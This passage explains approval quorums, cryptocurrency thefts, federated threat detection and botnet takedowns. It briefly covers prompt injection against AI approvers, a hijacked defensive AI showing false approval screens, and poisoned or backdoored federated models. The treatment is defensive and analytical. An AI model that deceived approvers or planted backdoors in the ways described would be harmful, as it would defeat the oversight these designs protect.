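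3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

It blocks a proper action if at least two are absent:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The table repeats the calculation for other rules. Its third column adds a 0.1% chance that a single cause, such as a screen that shows every approver false information, corrupts all of them at once.

| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent approvers | Wrongful approval with a 0.1% shared cause | Proper action blocked |
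|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If the approvers are independent, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 makes wrongful approval about 300 times less likely. With the shared cause, the change hardly helps, because the risk cannot fall below 0.1% however many approvers there are. Blockage still rises twentyfold. Once a quorum has a few members, money is better spent on removing what they have in common than on adding another member.

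The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 in every column, so spare approvers are worth having. They are especially useful in defence, where an attacker may want the action blocked. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker who corrupts any one approver can keep an infected server online.

### Nine keys and one company

In the 2022 Ronin theft, the approvers were much less independent than they looked. Ronin is a cryptocurrency network that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals through its "bridge" to another network required signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transfers.

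Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), a surge of users overloaded the network in November 2021, and Axie DAO, which ran another validator, let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When hackers got into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022, they therefore had the five signatures they needed. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked currency, worth about $600 million in total when Sky Mavis disclosed the theft.

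Nine independent validators, each with a 1% chance of corruption, would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of wrongly approving a withdrawal. At Ronin, the probability was that of somebody breaking into Sky Mavis. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the break-in began with a phishing attack on one employee. Sky Mavis did not monitor large withdrawals and learned of the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

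Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the network, and raised it to eight after the theft. If each validator is independently unavailable 5% of the time, that change increases the chance of a blocked withdrawal from about 0.003% to 7%. The company also began adding validators and planned to require human approval for very large withdrawals.

### Signing what nobody could read

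The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept more than $1.4 billion in a wallet that needed signatures from three separate people, who all relied on the same web page. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the February 2025 theft. Attackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's web interface, and altered the page's code. The page still worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved a routine transfer, the code substituted an order that gave the attackers control of the wallet. It then put the original details back next to the signature, so the next signer saw the same harmless request.

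Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address on the page, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. An expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faults them for approving the order without checking its full details on their hardware wallets, the separate devices that hold the keys. Both accounts may be right, but the check would have been hard because even a device that displayed the order would have shown mostly unreadable code. One clue was a setting of 1 where a normal transfer has 0, but Bybit had used 1 legitimately the month before.

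Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) confirms that every signer used the compromised interface, so additional signers would have seen the same false page. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet whose orders people can read, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. A defensive AI needs the same separation. If the AI also runs the approval screen, an intruder who takes over the AI can display "isolate one laptop" while sending an order to wipe every laptop.

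### Approvals that give away control

Later thefts exposed two more weaknesses. At Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, any two of five council members could change the administrator with immediate effect. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that attackers misled two members into signing orders, using a feature that keeps a signed order valid indefinitely. Drift replaced a council member on 27 March 2026, which happened to cancel the signatures, but the attackers collected new ones within three days. On 1 April they used the new signatures to withdraw about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reported that experts suspected North Korea, which the FBI had already blamed for the Ronin and Bybit thefts.

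BlockSec recommends approvals that expire and a mandatory delay before a new administrator takes over. The root-key ceremony also relies on signatures made in advance, but those expire. A delay helps only if somebody is watching. Nobody at Ronin noticed the loss for six days, so a one-day delay would not have helped there.

The Binance theft of October 2026 did not require approval from several people, because exchanges pay customers from wallets that sign automatically around the clock. Binance's *Security Incident Update* says the company found no evidence that a key had leaked, and that the attacker appeared to have submitted withdrawals through a service on its network. Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) explains that one wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 kinds of asset. The attacker got it to sign fifty copies of an authorisation, each with a different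 transaction number, because only a copy with the wallet's next number would work. One copy matched and gave the attacker's program control of the wallet, which the program then emptied in one transaction. Dividing the key among several machines would not have helped if each machine signed whatever the service on Binance's network sent.

At Bybit, Drift and Binance, the most damaging order changed who was in control, and the losses followed from that. A defensive AI receives similar orders whenever somebody adds an administrator, replaces an approver or installs a new version of the AI. These orders should require a stricter quorum than any single wipe, even though they look like routine administration.

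### Rubber stamps and slow answers

An approver who has seen thousands of sound requests will tend to stop reading them. Suppose the first of two approvers is careful and passes 1% of bad requests, while the second reads one request in five and approves the rest unread. Together they pass about 0.8% of bad requests, 80 times as many as two careful approvers would. Even more will pass if the first approver becomes less careful because there is a second.

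The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. If a hospital's AI sent 300 requests a day and each took two minutes to check, an approver would need ten hours to check them all, compared with 20 minutes for ten requests. The hospital could also test approvers by mixing in fake requests that should be refused and seeing who approves them. Some airports test their scanner staff in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't there.

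Requiring approvals also delays the response, though the delay depends more on the design of the quorum than on the number of signatures. If three approvers respond independently at random times, each taking ten minutes on average, two of them will have answered after about eight minutes, which is faster than waiting for one named person. Waiting for all three takes about 18 minutes. But even in eight minutes, ransomware that encrypts 1,000 files a minute would encrypt 8,000 files.

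For such cases the AI could act at once, but only temporarily. It might stop the radiology server from changing files for 15 minutes while still letting surgeons open their images. The block would then end unless a technician confirmed it, and a quorum would decide on anything permanent. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could make the AI repeat the block all day, so the number of blocks also needs a limit.

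### Overrides

Sometimes the approvers cannot answer, perhaps because the attack has cut off their phones. Most organisations keep an emergency override for this, and an intruder will look for it first. Attackers could use Sky Mavis's borrowed signing permission, an emergency measure, because it was still active three months after the emergency ended. An override should expire automatically, and using it should alert every approver through a channel that the person using it cannot switch off.

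Any procedure that bypasses the full quorum should allow fewer actions than the quorum can approve. One person might be allowed to halt a rollout or cancel a wipe, since a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay. Switching off the monitoring is also a way of stopping something, but it should need several approvals because it is exactly what an attacker wants.

### Could an AI be one of the approvers?

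AI approvers would avoid some of the weaknesses of human ones. They would rarely be unavailable, and they can read the raw code that Bybit's signers could not. An AI could have flagged that the order would replace the program controlling the wallet.

An attacker may write part of the request and use prompt injection to deceive an AI approver. Copies of a model tend to make the same errors, so three copies should count as one approver at most. The AI that proposes an action should not count at all. If AI systems could fill the whole quorum, whoever supplied or commanded them would have every vote, and nobody would have to answer personally for an approval.

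Letting an AI refuse an action is safer than letting it replace a human signature. Suppose an AI reviews every request that passes a 2-of-3 human quorum, catches 90% of wrongful ones independently of the people, and mistakenly refuses 2% of proper ones. Wrongful approvals fall from 0.03% to 0.003%, while blockages of proper requests rise from 0.7% to 2.7%. People would need a way to appeal mistaken refusals, for example with an extra signature.

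A fixed program of the kind Rivas and colleagues suggest can do part of this job more predictably. If its rule is "no more than 100 wipes an hour", the wording of a request cannot change the result. But it cannot detect a harmful order that stays within the limit, so it works best alongside the people and the AI.

### Matching the quorum to the action

A workable rule is to set the number of approvals by how hard an action is to reverse, raise it with the number of people and machines affected, and handle urgency by looking for a smaller, temporary action. Urgency alone should not lower the quorum for something permanent, because an attacker can easily create a sense of urgency. For the hospital, the rule might produce something like this:

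| Action | Reversible? | Scale | Urgency | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one server from changing files for 15 minutes | Mostly | One server | Seconds | AI alone; a technician must confirm or it ends |
| Disconnect a ward's computers | Partly, but patients may suffer | Dozens of machines | Minutes | Any two of five on call, including a clinician |
| Search a named employee's messages | No, because nobody can unsee them | One person | Usually days | Two people, one of them outside the management |
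| Wipe hundreds of laptops | Only where backups exist | Much of the hospital | Rarely urgent | Three of five, in batches |
| Change the approvers or the AI's permissions | Perhaps not, if an intruder does it | Everything | Days | Four of five, after a day's notice to all |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. A hospital with three technicians could not supply enough approvers for every row without outside help. It could share on-call approvers with neighbouring hospitals or hire a security company, provided that the approvers did not all log in through the same service.

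Some actions are urgent and have effects that can't be reversed. If an attacker is changing the doses on drug pumps, for example, the hospital may have to cut the pumps off immediately, and no later vote can undo the harm of a missed dose. The approvers can consent in advance to cutting off a stated set of pumps, under stated conditions and until a stated date. Nurses would also need to know how to run the pumps by hand.

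## Can organisations detect threats together without pooling raw data?

Quorum approval divides the power to act, but defenders also have to decide who may see the data. An attack can leave traces at several banks, hospitals or phone companies, which often cannot share their records for legal or commercial reasons. Combining the records in one database would also let a thief steal them all at once. Federated detection addresses these problems by having each participant keep its raw data and share only computed results, such as the answer to a query or an adjustment to an AI model.

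### What one organisation cannot see

Suppose a criminal moves $9,000 from an account at bank A to one at bank B, then to one at bank C, and then back to bank A. Each bank sees one payment come in and one go out, like thousands of others that day. Only someone who can follow all three payments will notice the loop. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) lists such loops as a well-known laundering pattern, along with "scatter-gather" flows, which spread money over many accounts and then collect it again.

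Organisations can also help each other when each attack hits only one of them. A hospital that has never seen a certain kind of ransomware could learn to recognise it from one that has. This requires sharing only general patterns, whereas finding the loop requires information about particular accounts. Federated methods are much better at spreading general patterns than at linking the pieces of one scheme.

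### Indicators and private matching

The simplest method is to share indicators, which are specific signs of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the number of an account that received stolen money. Sharing them takes little effort and exposes little data, but attackers can switch to a new file or account. Participants also have to use the same labels to mean the same things. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what it means, and that a standards committee has set up a forum to address this.

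Some lists are too sensitive to circulate. A customer under suspicion may be innocent, and a guilty one might hear of it. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Scrambling the account numbers with a public formula would not be enough, because there are only 100 million eight-digit numbers and a computer could scramble them all and compare. A common method therefore adds a secret from each side:

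1. Both banks turn each account number into another number by the same public rule. Say that one account becomes 3.
2. Bank A raises this to its secret power, 3, and bank B raises it to its own secret power, 5. They use arithmetic modulo 23, so bank A gets 4 and bank B gets 13.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the number it received. Bank B raises 4 to the power 5 and bank A raises 13 to the power 3. Both get 12.
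4. The equal results show that the account is on both lists.

The results agree because the order of the two powers makes no difference. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can practically work out the secret powers. Each bank learns which entries match and roughly how long the other list is. A dishonest bank could still add people to its list out of curiosity, so the banks need to limit the number of queries. The method also needs exact matches. A misspelled name, like the one that hid Abdulmutallab's visa in 2009, would produce a different number and match nothing.

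### Training one model in many places

Federated learning spreads general patterns. An AI model contains many numbers, called weights, which determine how it scores a payment or a burst of network traffic. Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe a cycle that repeats until the model is good enough:

1. A central server, often called the aggregator, sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
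2. Each participant trains the model on its own records, which changes the weights.
3. Each participant sends its update, meaning the changed weights, back to the server.
4. The server averages the updates into a new model.

In the standard version, participants with more records count for more. If participant *i* has *n*ᵢ records and ends up with weight *w*ᵢ, the new weight is

(*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …).

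Suppose a small hospital has 1,000 records and a large one has 9,000. After training, one model weight is 0.8 at the small hospital and 0.2 at the large one. The average, with each hospital counted in proportion to its records, is 0.26. If the small hospital's weight had risen because it alone had met a new attack, averaging would remove most of what its model had learned about that attack.

### Hiding an update inside a sum

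Each organisation keeps its raw records, but the model updates it shares can reveal them. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies a payment's amount and hour by one weight each, then adds a constant. If a bank trains it on a single payment and the model's error is 0.5, the two weights and the constant change in proportion to 0.5 times the amount, 0.5 times the hour, and 0.5. For a payment of $9,000 (entered as 9) at 3 a.m., the changes are in the proportion 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third to recover the amount, 9, and the hour, 3.

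Real updates combine many records, which makes individual records harder to recover. But *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warns that attackers might still reconstruct original data from the updates.

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server. Every pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In this example, the banks add or subtract multiples of 100 to keep each result between 0 and 99, so 118 becomes 18 and −85 becomes 15.

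| Bank | True update | Mask shared with the other banks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 (with B), +25 (with C) | 70 |
| B | 3 | −40 (with A), +70 (with C) | 33 |
| C | 10 | −25 (with A), −70 (with B) | 15 |

The server adds 70, 33 and 15 and gets 118, which wraps around to 18. This is the true total of 5, 3 and 10, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns only the total, since bank A's 70 could hide any update from 0 to 99. If the server publishes the total, bank A can work out that the other two updates add up to 13, but not what each one is. Conspiring with the server wouldn't reveal more, because neither of them knows the mask that B and C share. But if banks A and B conspire, they can subtract their own updates from the total to find bank C's. Secure aggregation therefore protects better in a large group.

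If bank C's connection fails after the others have sent their numbers, its masks do not cancel and the total is useless. Practical systems use threshold cryptography, the key-splitting method behind some quorums, to let the remaining banks recover the missing masks.

### Adding noise

The total or the finished model can still reveal something about an unusual record. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. The protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about any one record. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

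Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, measured how much the noise weakens fraud detection. The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, three large banks and a security firm, simulated five banks with artificial payments. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The federated model scored 0.920 without noise, 0.879 with ε = 10 and 0.791 with ε = 1.

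The paper calls the guarantee at ε = 10 strong, which is generous given a factor of 22,000, although real attacks may achieve far less than the worst case. The guarantee also covers only one payment at a time, so a customer with hundreds of payments has weaker protection. In this test, meaningful privacy requires an ε closer to 1, which noticeably reduces detection.

### How much detection survives

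In the same simulation, federated learning without added noise performed almost as well as pooling the data. Roth and colleagues gave each bank 200,000 payments, about 0.5–0.6% of them fraudulent, with a different mix of fraud types at each bank. After 20 rounds, the federated model scored 0.903, compared with 0.925 for a model trained on all the data together and 0.643 for models that each bank trained alone. Federated learning therefore achieved 92% of the improvement that pooling would have brought, without the banks sharing payment records. Most of the gain came from types of fraud that were missing from a bank's own data, on which the federated model could score above 0.94.

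These are good results in favourable conditions. Simple rules generated the frauds, the banks were all the same size, and nobody cheated.

Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported a similar gain from trials with 13 international banks. On ten million artificial transactions, a federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as models trained at one institution. That could mean identifying 20% of frauds instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%, and the difference would matter to a bank deciding whether to join. In a separate test, participants used privacy technologies to check suspicious accounts with each other across borders in real time. Swift planned to repeat the work with real transactions.

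Results on network intrusion data are more mixed. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (Azad and Atkison, 2026) used a public collection of network traffic that researchers had staged in 2017, divided among six simulated participants so that most kinds of attack were concentrated at one of them. Its "personalised" method trains a shared model, then lets each participant adjust its own copy. The table gives F1 scores that weight eight kinds of traffic equally, however rare they are.

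| Training method | Tested on participants' own traffic | Tested on a mix of everyone's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All data pooled | 0.796 | 0.684 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| Personalised federated learning | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Each participant alone | 0.829 | 0.591 |

On a participant's own traffic, the personalised method clearly beats plain averaging but does only about as well as a model trained alone. Joining helps a participant detect attacks that hit others first. When Azad and Atkison tested each model only on the other five participants' traffic, models trained alone scored 0.528 and personalised ones scored a modestly higher 0.578. Rare attacks remained hard to detect even on local traffic, where the personalised models had an overall accuracy of 99% but found only 56% of botnet activity and 31% of the rarest category, which had just 14 test examples.

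Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, again using staged traffic, made the differences between participants more extreme. Each of their 15 participants had harmless traffic and one type of denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests until it stops responding. The smallest participant had 323 training examples and the largest had nearly 1.5 million. If all 15 took part in a round, plain averaging would give the smallest a weight of 0.008% and the largest 36%.

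Plain averaging had a mean score of 0.889 but scored only 0.56, 0.61 and 0.78 on the three hardest attacks. The data for two of those attacks came from the smallest participants. The third had plenty of examples, but it used a different network protocol from most of the other attacks, so the averaged model suited it badly. A method called FLAD, in which participants report how well the shared model works for them and the server gives more training to those for whom it works poorly, scored at least 0.95 on every attack. This shows that a better method can improve detection of rare attacks, but the study had no pooled model for comparison, so it doesn't show how close FLAD comes to pooling.

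Other researchers have also found that uneven data lowers performance. In *AndroIDS* (2025), which detects intrusions on Android phones, the four performance scores were between 94% and 97% with pooled data, and between 85% and 93% when each participant had mostly one kind of example. In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) propose that participants also exchange a "prototype" of each attack, roughly a typical example, so that rare attacks are not lost in the averaging.

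### Following money between banks

Laundering is a harder test because the evidence lies in the links between institutions. Project Aurora's researchers created two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They hid laundering schemes in the data and compared several ways for the institutions to cooperate in finding them. In the pooled versions, the institutions encrypted people's identities and added noise to the payment details before sharing them. BIS had hoped to use only homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, but the encrypted files were too large to handle.

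| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms than with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | – |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Federated learning only | Slightly under 70% | 40% |
| National pools, with federated learning across borders | 70% | Over 75% |
| One cross-border pool | 75% | 80% |

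BIS's main result is that institutions found up to three times as many launderers when they cooperated. But this compares machine learning on pooled data with fixed rules at each institution separately, so part of the gain comes from better software. Federated learning alone cut false alarms by no more than machine learning did at each institution separately. BIS also writes that federated learning found twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would be about 50% of them and no improvement on machine learning at each institution separately. The pooled systems had a clearer advantage in tracing networks. The federated model helped each institution spot its own suspicious accounts, but could miss the connections between them.

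In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the missing information with a simpler method. When a customer of bank A pays an account at bank B, both banks record the payment. Bank A can therefore use its own records of all the account's dealings with its customers to estimate what that account is like, although bank A cannot see the account's payments to bank C.

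The test used an artificial set of payments, with the banks divided into 4 to 32 groups. Using these records raised the F1 score by a median of 0.275 compared with a federated method that discarded payments between groups. That comparison favours the method, because the discarded payments were useful data. More impressively, for two of the models, the score fell by less than 0.03 as the number of groups rose from 4 to 32.

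The groups did better still when they shared two numbers for each account, its total payments in and out. They then often matched the score of a pooled model. In the loop through banks A, B and C, for example, bank A sees one payment into the account at bank B. If bank B reports that the account has had exactly one payment in and one out, the account looks like a stopover.

Counts are also easy to protect. In a separate simulation, sharing them improved detection by 0.047 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 0.042 of that gain remained after adding noise at ε = 0.1, which changes each count by about 20 on average. Researchers have also tried sharing richer summaries that an AI model computes for each account. *FedGraph-VASP* (2026) does this for cryptocurrency firms and reaches an F1 score of 0.508, against 0.453 for a rival method. But when Losavio and colleagues added noise to such summaries,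 the benefit disappeared even at ε near 195, where the privacy guarantee is practically worthless. Banks that want formal privacy are therefore better off sharing a few simple numbers.

Some organisations can already see activity across many others. Fintech News describes Project Hertha, in which BIS and the Bank of England looked for coordinated crime in the data of a payment system that handles transactions between many banks. Using existing data avoids building a new pool, but the system's operator knows little about the customers behind the payments and gains more power to observe people's spending.

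### Poisoned updates

A participant can also attack the shared model by sending a false update, which is called poisoning. Suppose four honest banks each send an update of 2 and a fifth, hacked by criminals, sends −8. The average is 0, so the model doesn't change that round. A subtler attacker might plant a backdoor, training the model to ignore payments with a certain reference code while working normally on everything else. Ordinary accuracy tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

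Robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual updates. The server could take the middle value, which is 2 in this example, instead of the average, or it could limit the size of each update. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports that a method of this kind defeated many known attacks with very little loss of accuracy. But an honest participant that has encountered a new attack may also send an unusual update, so a strict filter could discard the information that the others most need.

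Filtering also conflicts with secure aggregation. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that the standard robust methods need one party that can see every update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. If bank C in the masking example had sent a poisoned update of 60 instead of 10, the server would have received 65 instead of 15, and both numbers look equally random. The total would have been 68, and the server could not have told which bank was responsible.

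*ByzSFL* (2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. Bank C might have to prove that its hidden update lies between 0 and 20. It could not prove this for an update of 60, but a poisoned update of 19 would pass. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) instead evaluates only the combined model. Participants test it on their own data and report the results, which the server uses to give each participant a reputation and to choose who trains next. This works with masked updates, but a backdoor that doesn't affect results on ordinary data could go undetected, and participants might lie about their results.

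The server may also cheat, by dropping a participant's update or replacing the result. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) require the server to publish a proof that it filtered and combined the updates by the agreed rule. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any update. In tests with poisoned updates, the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average, and the proofs took minutes. The method assumes that no more than half of the participants are malicious, and the server still sees every update.

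Ideally, participants would have hidden updates, protection from poisoning and an honest server together. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out hidden updates because combining all three was too much for one paper. For now, a group has to decide whom it distrusts most. Five hospitals that know each other well might choose to hide their updates from an outside technology company. A network open to hundreds of small firms should probably give priority to preventing poisoning.

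### Who sets the target

Federated detection keeps each organisation's data separate, but someone still runs the central server. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* describes a design for Swift in which this server coordinates the banks and combines their results. Whoever controls such a server may be able to choose the participants, set the weight of each and decide when to release a new model.

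Choosing what the model looks for gives even more power. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to recognise stolen patient files leaving their networks. The model's operator could add examples of staff emailing journalists and label them as theft. Every hospital would then be searching for whistleblowers, even though no raw data had moved. Function creep like this needs no central database, and privacy technology does not prevent it. The hospitals could require a quorum to approve any change to what the model looks for, inspect the definitions and training examples behind each change, and test each new model before using it.

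A bad version of a shared model can also reach every participant as quickly as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Personalised copies may differ enough to reduce this risk a little. Participants would be safer if each kept its own older detector running beside the shared one and decided for itself whether to act on an alert.

Participants also need a reason to report honestly. A bank that reports fraud may invite questions from its regulator, while its competitors share the benefit. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) compared truthful with incomplete reporting in artificial data from seven markets, and attributed 22–34% of the improvement from joint detection to better incentives and the rest to combining data. The group most needs the experience of large organisations, which may gain the least from joining because they have already met most attacks.

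### Which tasks still need shared records

No method removes the need to share some records when investigating an alert. A model may flag an account at bank B because of a pattern involving banks A and C, but an investigator at bank B cannot check the suspicion without seeing some of those banks' records. Hidden data also make mistakes harder to find. If one bank has recorded amounts in cents instead of dollars, nobody else can spot the error by looking at its files.

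| Task | Possible without pooling raw data? |
|---|---|
| Check whether another organisation knows a specific account, person or file | Yes, if both use the same identifier |
| Recognise a common attack that others have already met | Mostly, at some cost in accuracy |
| Recognise a rare attack that only one small participant has met | Sometimes, with methods that protect it from the average |
| Spot an account that is part of a laundering scheme | Often, from each bank's own records and a few shared counts |
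| Map a whole network across several institutions | Only in part |
| Connect vague reports that share no name or number | Not with these methods |
| Confirm a suspicion and decide what to do about a person | No, an investigator has to see the relevant records |

Most of the federated results above come from artificial or staged data, so the conclusion about whether joint detection works mostly or only sometimes may change. In July 2025, BIS used its *Project Aurora* web page to call for case studies of real use, as part of a second phase meant to lead to real-world trials.

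Banks could detect suspicious accounts jointly and then disclose the raw records of only those accounts, so that investigators could confirm the suspicion. A named official would first have to approve the request and log the reason. If Aurora's institutions had flagged 1% of their customers, investigators would have needed to open about 1,550 files instead of 155,250.

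## Who may disable computers that belong to someone else?

Investigators who have confirmed an attack may be unable to stop it, because the computers behind it belong to other people. They may be rented servers abroad, or the laptops of victims who don't know criminals are using them. Defenders have gained more power over such machines. In 2011 a court let Microsoft seize criminals' servers, and in 2021 another court let the FBI delete files from victims' computers without asking the owners. In August 2026 the US government announced a programme to let private companies break into foreign criminals' systems.

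### Botnets and sinkholes

A botnet is a group of infected computers that criminals control, usually without the owners noticing. A small program on each computer regularly contacts a command server for instructions, such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. A takedown seizes or disables the infrastructure behind an attack, usually the command servers, because a few of them may control a million computers.

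Infected computers find the server that sends them commands by a fixed numerical address or by a domain name. If they use a domain name, defenders can have it redirected to their own machine, called a sinkhole. The infected computers then contact the sinkhole, which sends no commands and records their addresses so that internet providers can warn the owners.

A sinkhole leaves the malware in place. Its operator takes over the criminals' channel to the infected machines and can often send commands through it. A sinkhole can therefore let its operator administer computers without their owners' consent.

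### Suing an unknown criminal

A private company in the United States can carry out a takedown through an ordinary civil lawsuit:

1. The company traces the servers and sues their unknown operators as "John Does". It might claim that they broke into its customers' computers or misused its trademarks.
2. It asks a judge for an emergency order without telling the operators, and the court keeps the case under seal. With a warning, the operators could move the botnet within hours.
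3. The judge orders domain registries to redirect names and hosting companies to disconnect servers, or authorises a physical seizure.
4. The court then unseals the case and the company tries to notify the operators. The emergency order normally lasts up to 14 days, after which the judge must decide whether to extend it. The operators hardly ever appear.

The company doesn't have to hack anyone, because the registries and hosts carry out the order on systems they already control.

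Microsoft used this route against Rustock, a botnet of about a million computers that could send up to 30 billion spam emails a day. The infected machines found their command servers mainly by fixed addresses, so redirecting domain names would not have been enough. Microsoft sued in Seattle in February 2011, and on 16 March US marshals, accompanied by its staff, seized the servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. The world's spam fell by about a third within days, according to the security company Symantec. Rustock did not return, and by Microsoft's count the number of infected addresses fell by more than half in three months as owners and internet providers cleaned up the machines.

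Three years later the same procedure cut off legitimate users. No-IP, a company in Nevada, provides stable names for home and small-business computers whose numerical addresses keep changing. Microsoft told a Nevada court that criminals were using about 18,000 of these names to control malware. After hearing only Microsoft's side, the judge gave it control of more than 20 No-IP domains, which carried about four million names. Microsoft meant to block the malicious names and pass on all other traffic, but its servers could not handle the load. People lost contact with their websites, home cameras and office machines, and No-IP put the number of affected customers at 1.8 million. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. In a settlement, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

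Microsoft's list included fewer than one in 200 of the names. No-IP said Microsoft had never asked it to remove the listed names. Secrecy made sense against Rustock's operators, who would have fled if warned, but No-IP was a known company in the judge's own state and could have explained at a hearing how much traffic its domains carried.

*Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) rates civil suits of this kind as low-risk. The risk is low for the company that sues, but at No-IP it fell on customers who had no part in the case. Microsoft has since used the method against Trickbot, a botnet that helped deliver ransomware, in 2020, and against RaccoonO365, a password-stealing service, in 2025. In 2026 Google used it to take dozens of domains from IPIDEA, which routed its customers' traffic through other people's home devices.

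### From criminals' servers to victims' machines

Seizing a server does not clean the computers it controlled. In April 2011, with a court's permission, the FBI replaced the Coreflood botnet's command servers and sent infected American machines an order to stop running the malware. It asked for the owner's written consent before uninstalling anything.

A change to the rules on search warrants in December 2016 made larger operations easier. Previously, a federal judge could approve searches only within their own district, one of 94 in the United States, with few exceptions. One judge can now authorise remote searches across the country in a hacking case if the damaged computers are in at least five districts. The rule covers searching computers and seizing or copying information. It does not mention repairs, but the Justice Department treats deleting malware as a form of seizure. Agents must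 make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, though a judge can allow a delay.

| Operation | Who had the capability | Who authorised it | What the code did | How owners found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January–April 2021 | German police, through the botnet's captured servers | German authorities | Cut machines off from the criminals, then uninstalled Emotet | Mostly from internet providers and national agencies |
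| Exchange, April 2021 | FBI, through back doors that hackers had left | A federal magistrate in Houston | Copied and deleted each back door | The FBI tried to contact them afterwards |
| Volt Typhoon, December 2023–January 2024 | FBI, through the malware on home and office routers | A federal court in Texas | Deleted the malware and blocked its communications | From the FBI or their internet provider, afterwards |
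| PlugX, August 2024–January 2025 | French police and the FBI, through a captured command server | A federal court in Pennsylvania, for American machines | Made the malware delete itself | From their internet provider, afterwards |

Hackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and installed web shells, small scripts that let them return. The FBI and CISA published advice on 10 March 2021, but hundreds of the shells remained at the end of the month. Hunton (2021) explains that the FBI sent a command through each shell, designed to make the server delete the shell and nothing else. Agents did this without telling the owners or getting their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

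The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, and the Justice Department warned owners that they might still need to install the fix and remove intruders. A command that did more could have protected owners better, but the FBI would have had to alter working email systems it knew little about.

The Emotet malware had infected about 1.6 million computers, and ransomware gangs often used it to get into them. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers and used them to distribute a replacement file that German police had written. The file cut each machine's link to the criminals and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April, which gave administrators three months to look for other malware. Machines in the United States also received the file, so German police changed computers outside their jurisdiction.

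Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, hid its attacks on American infrastructure by sending them through hundreds of infected old routers. The FBI blocked the malware's communications in a way that owners could easily reverse, since restarting a router removed the block. But a restarted router could then be infected again, because manufacturers no longer issued security fixes for most of these models.

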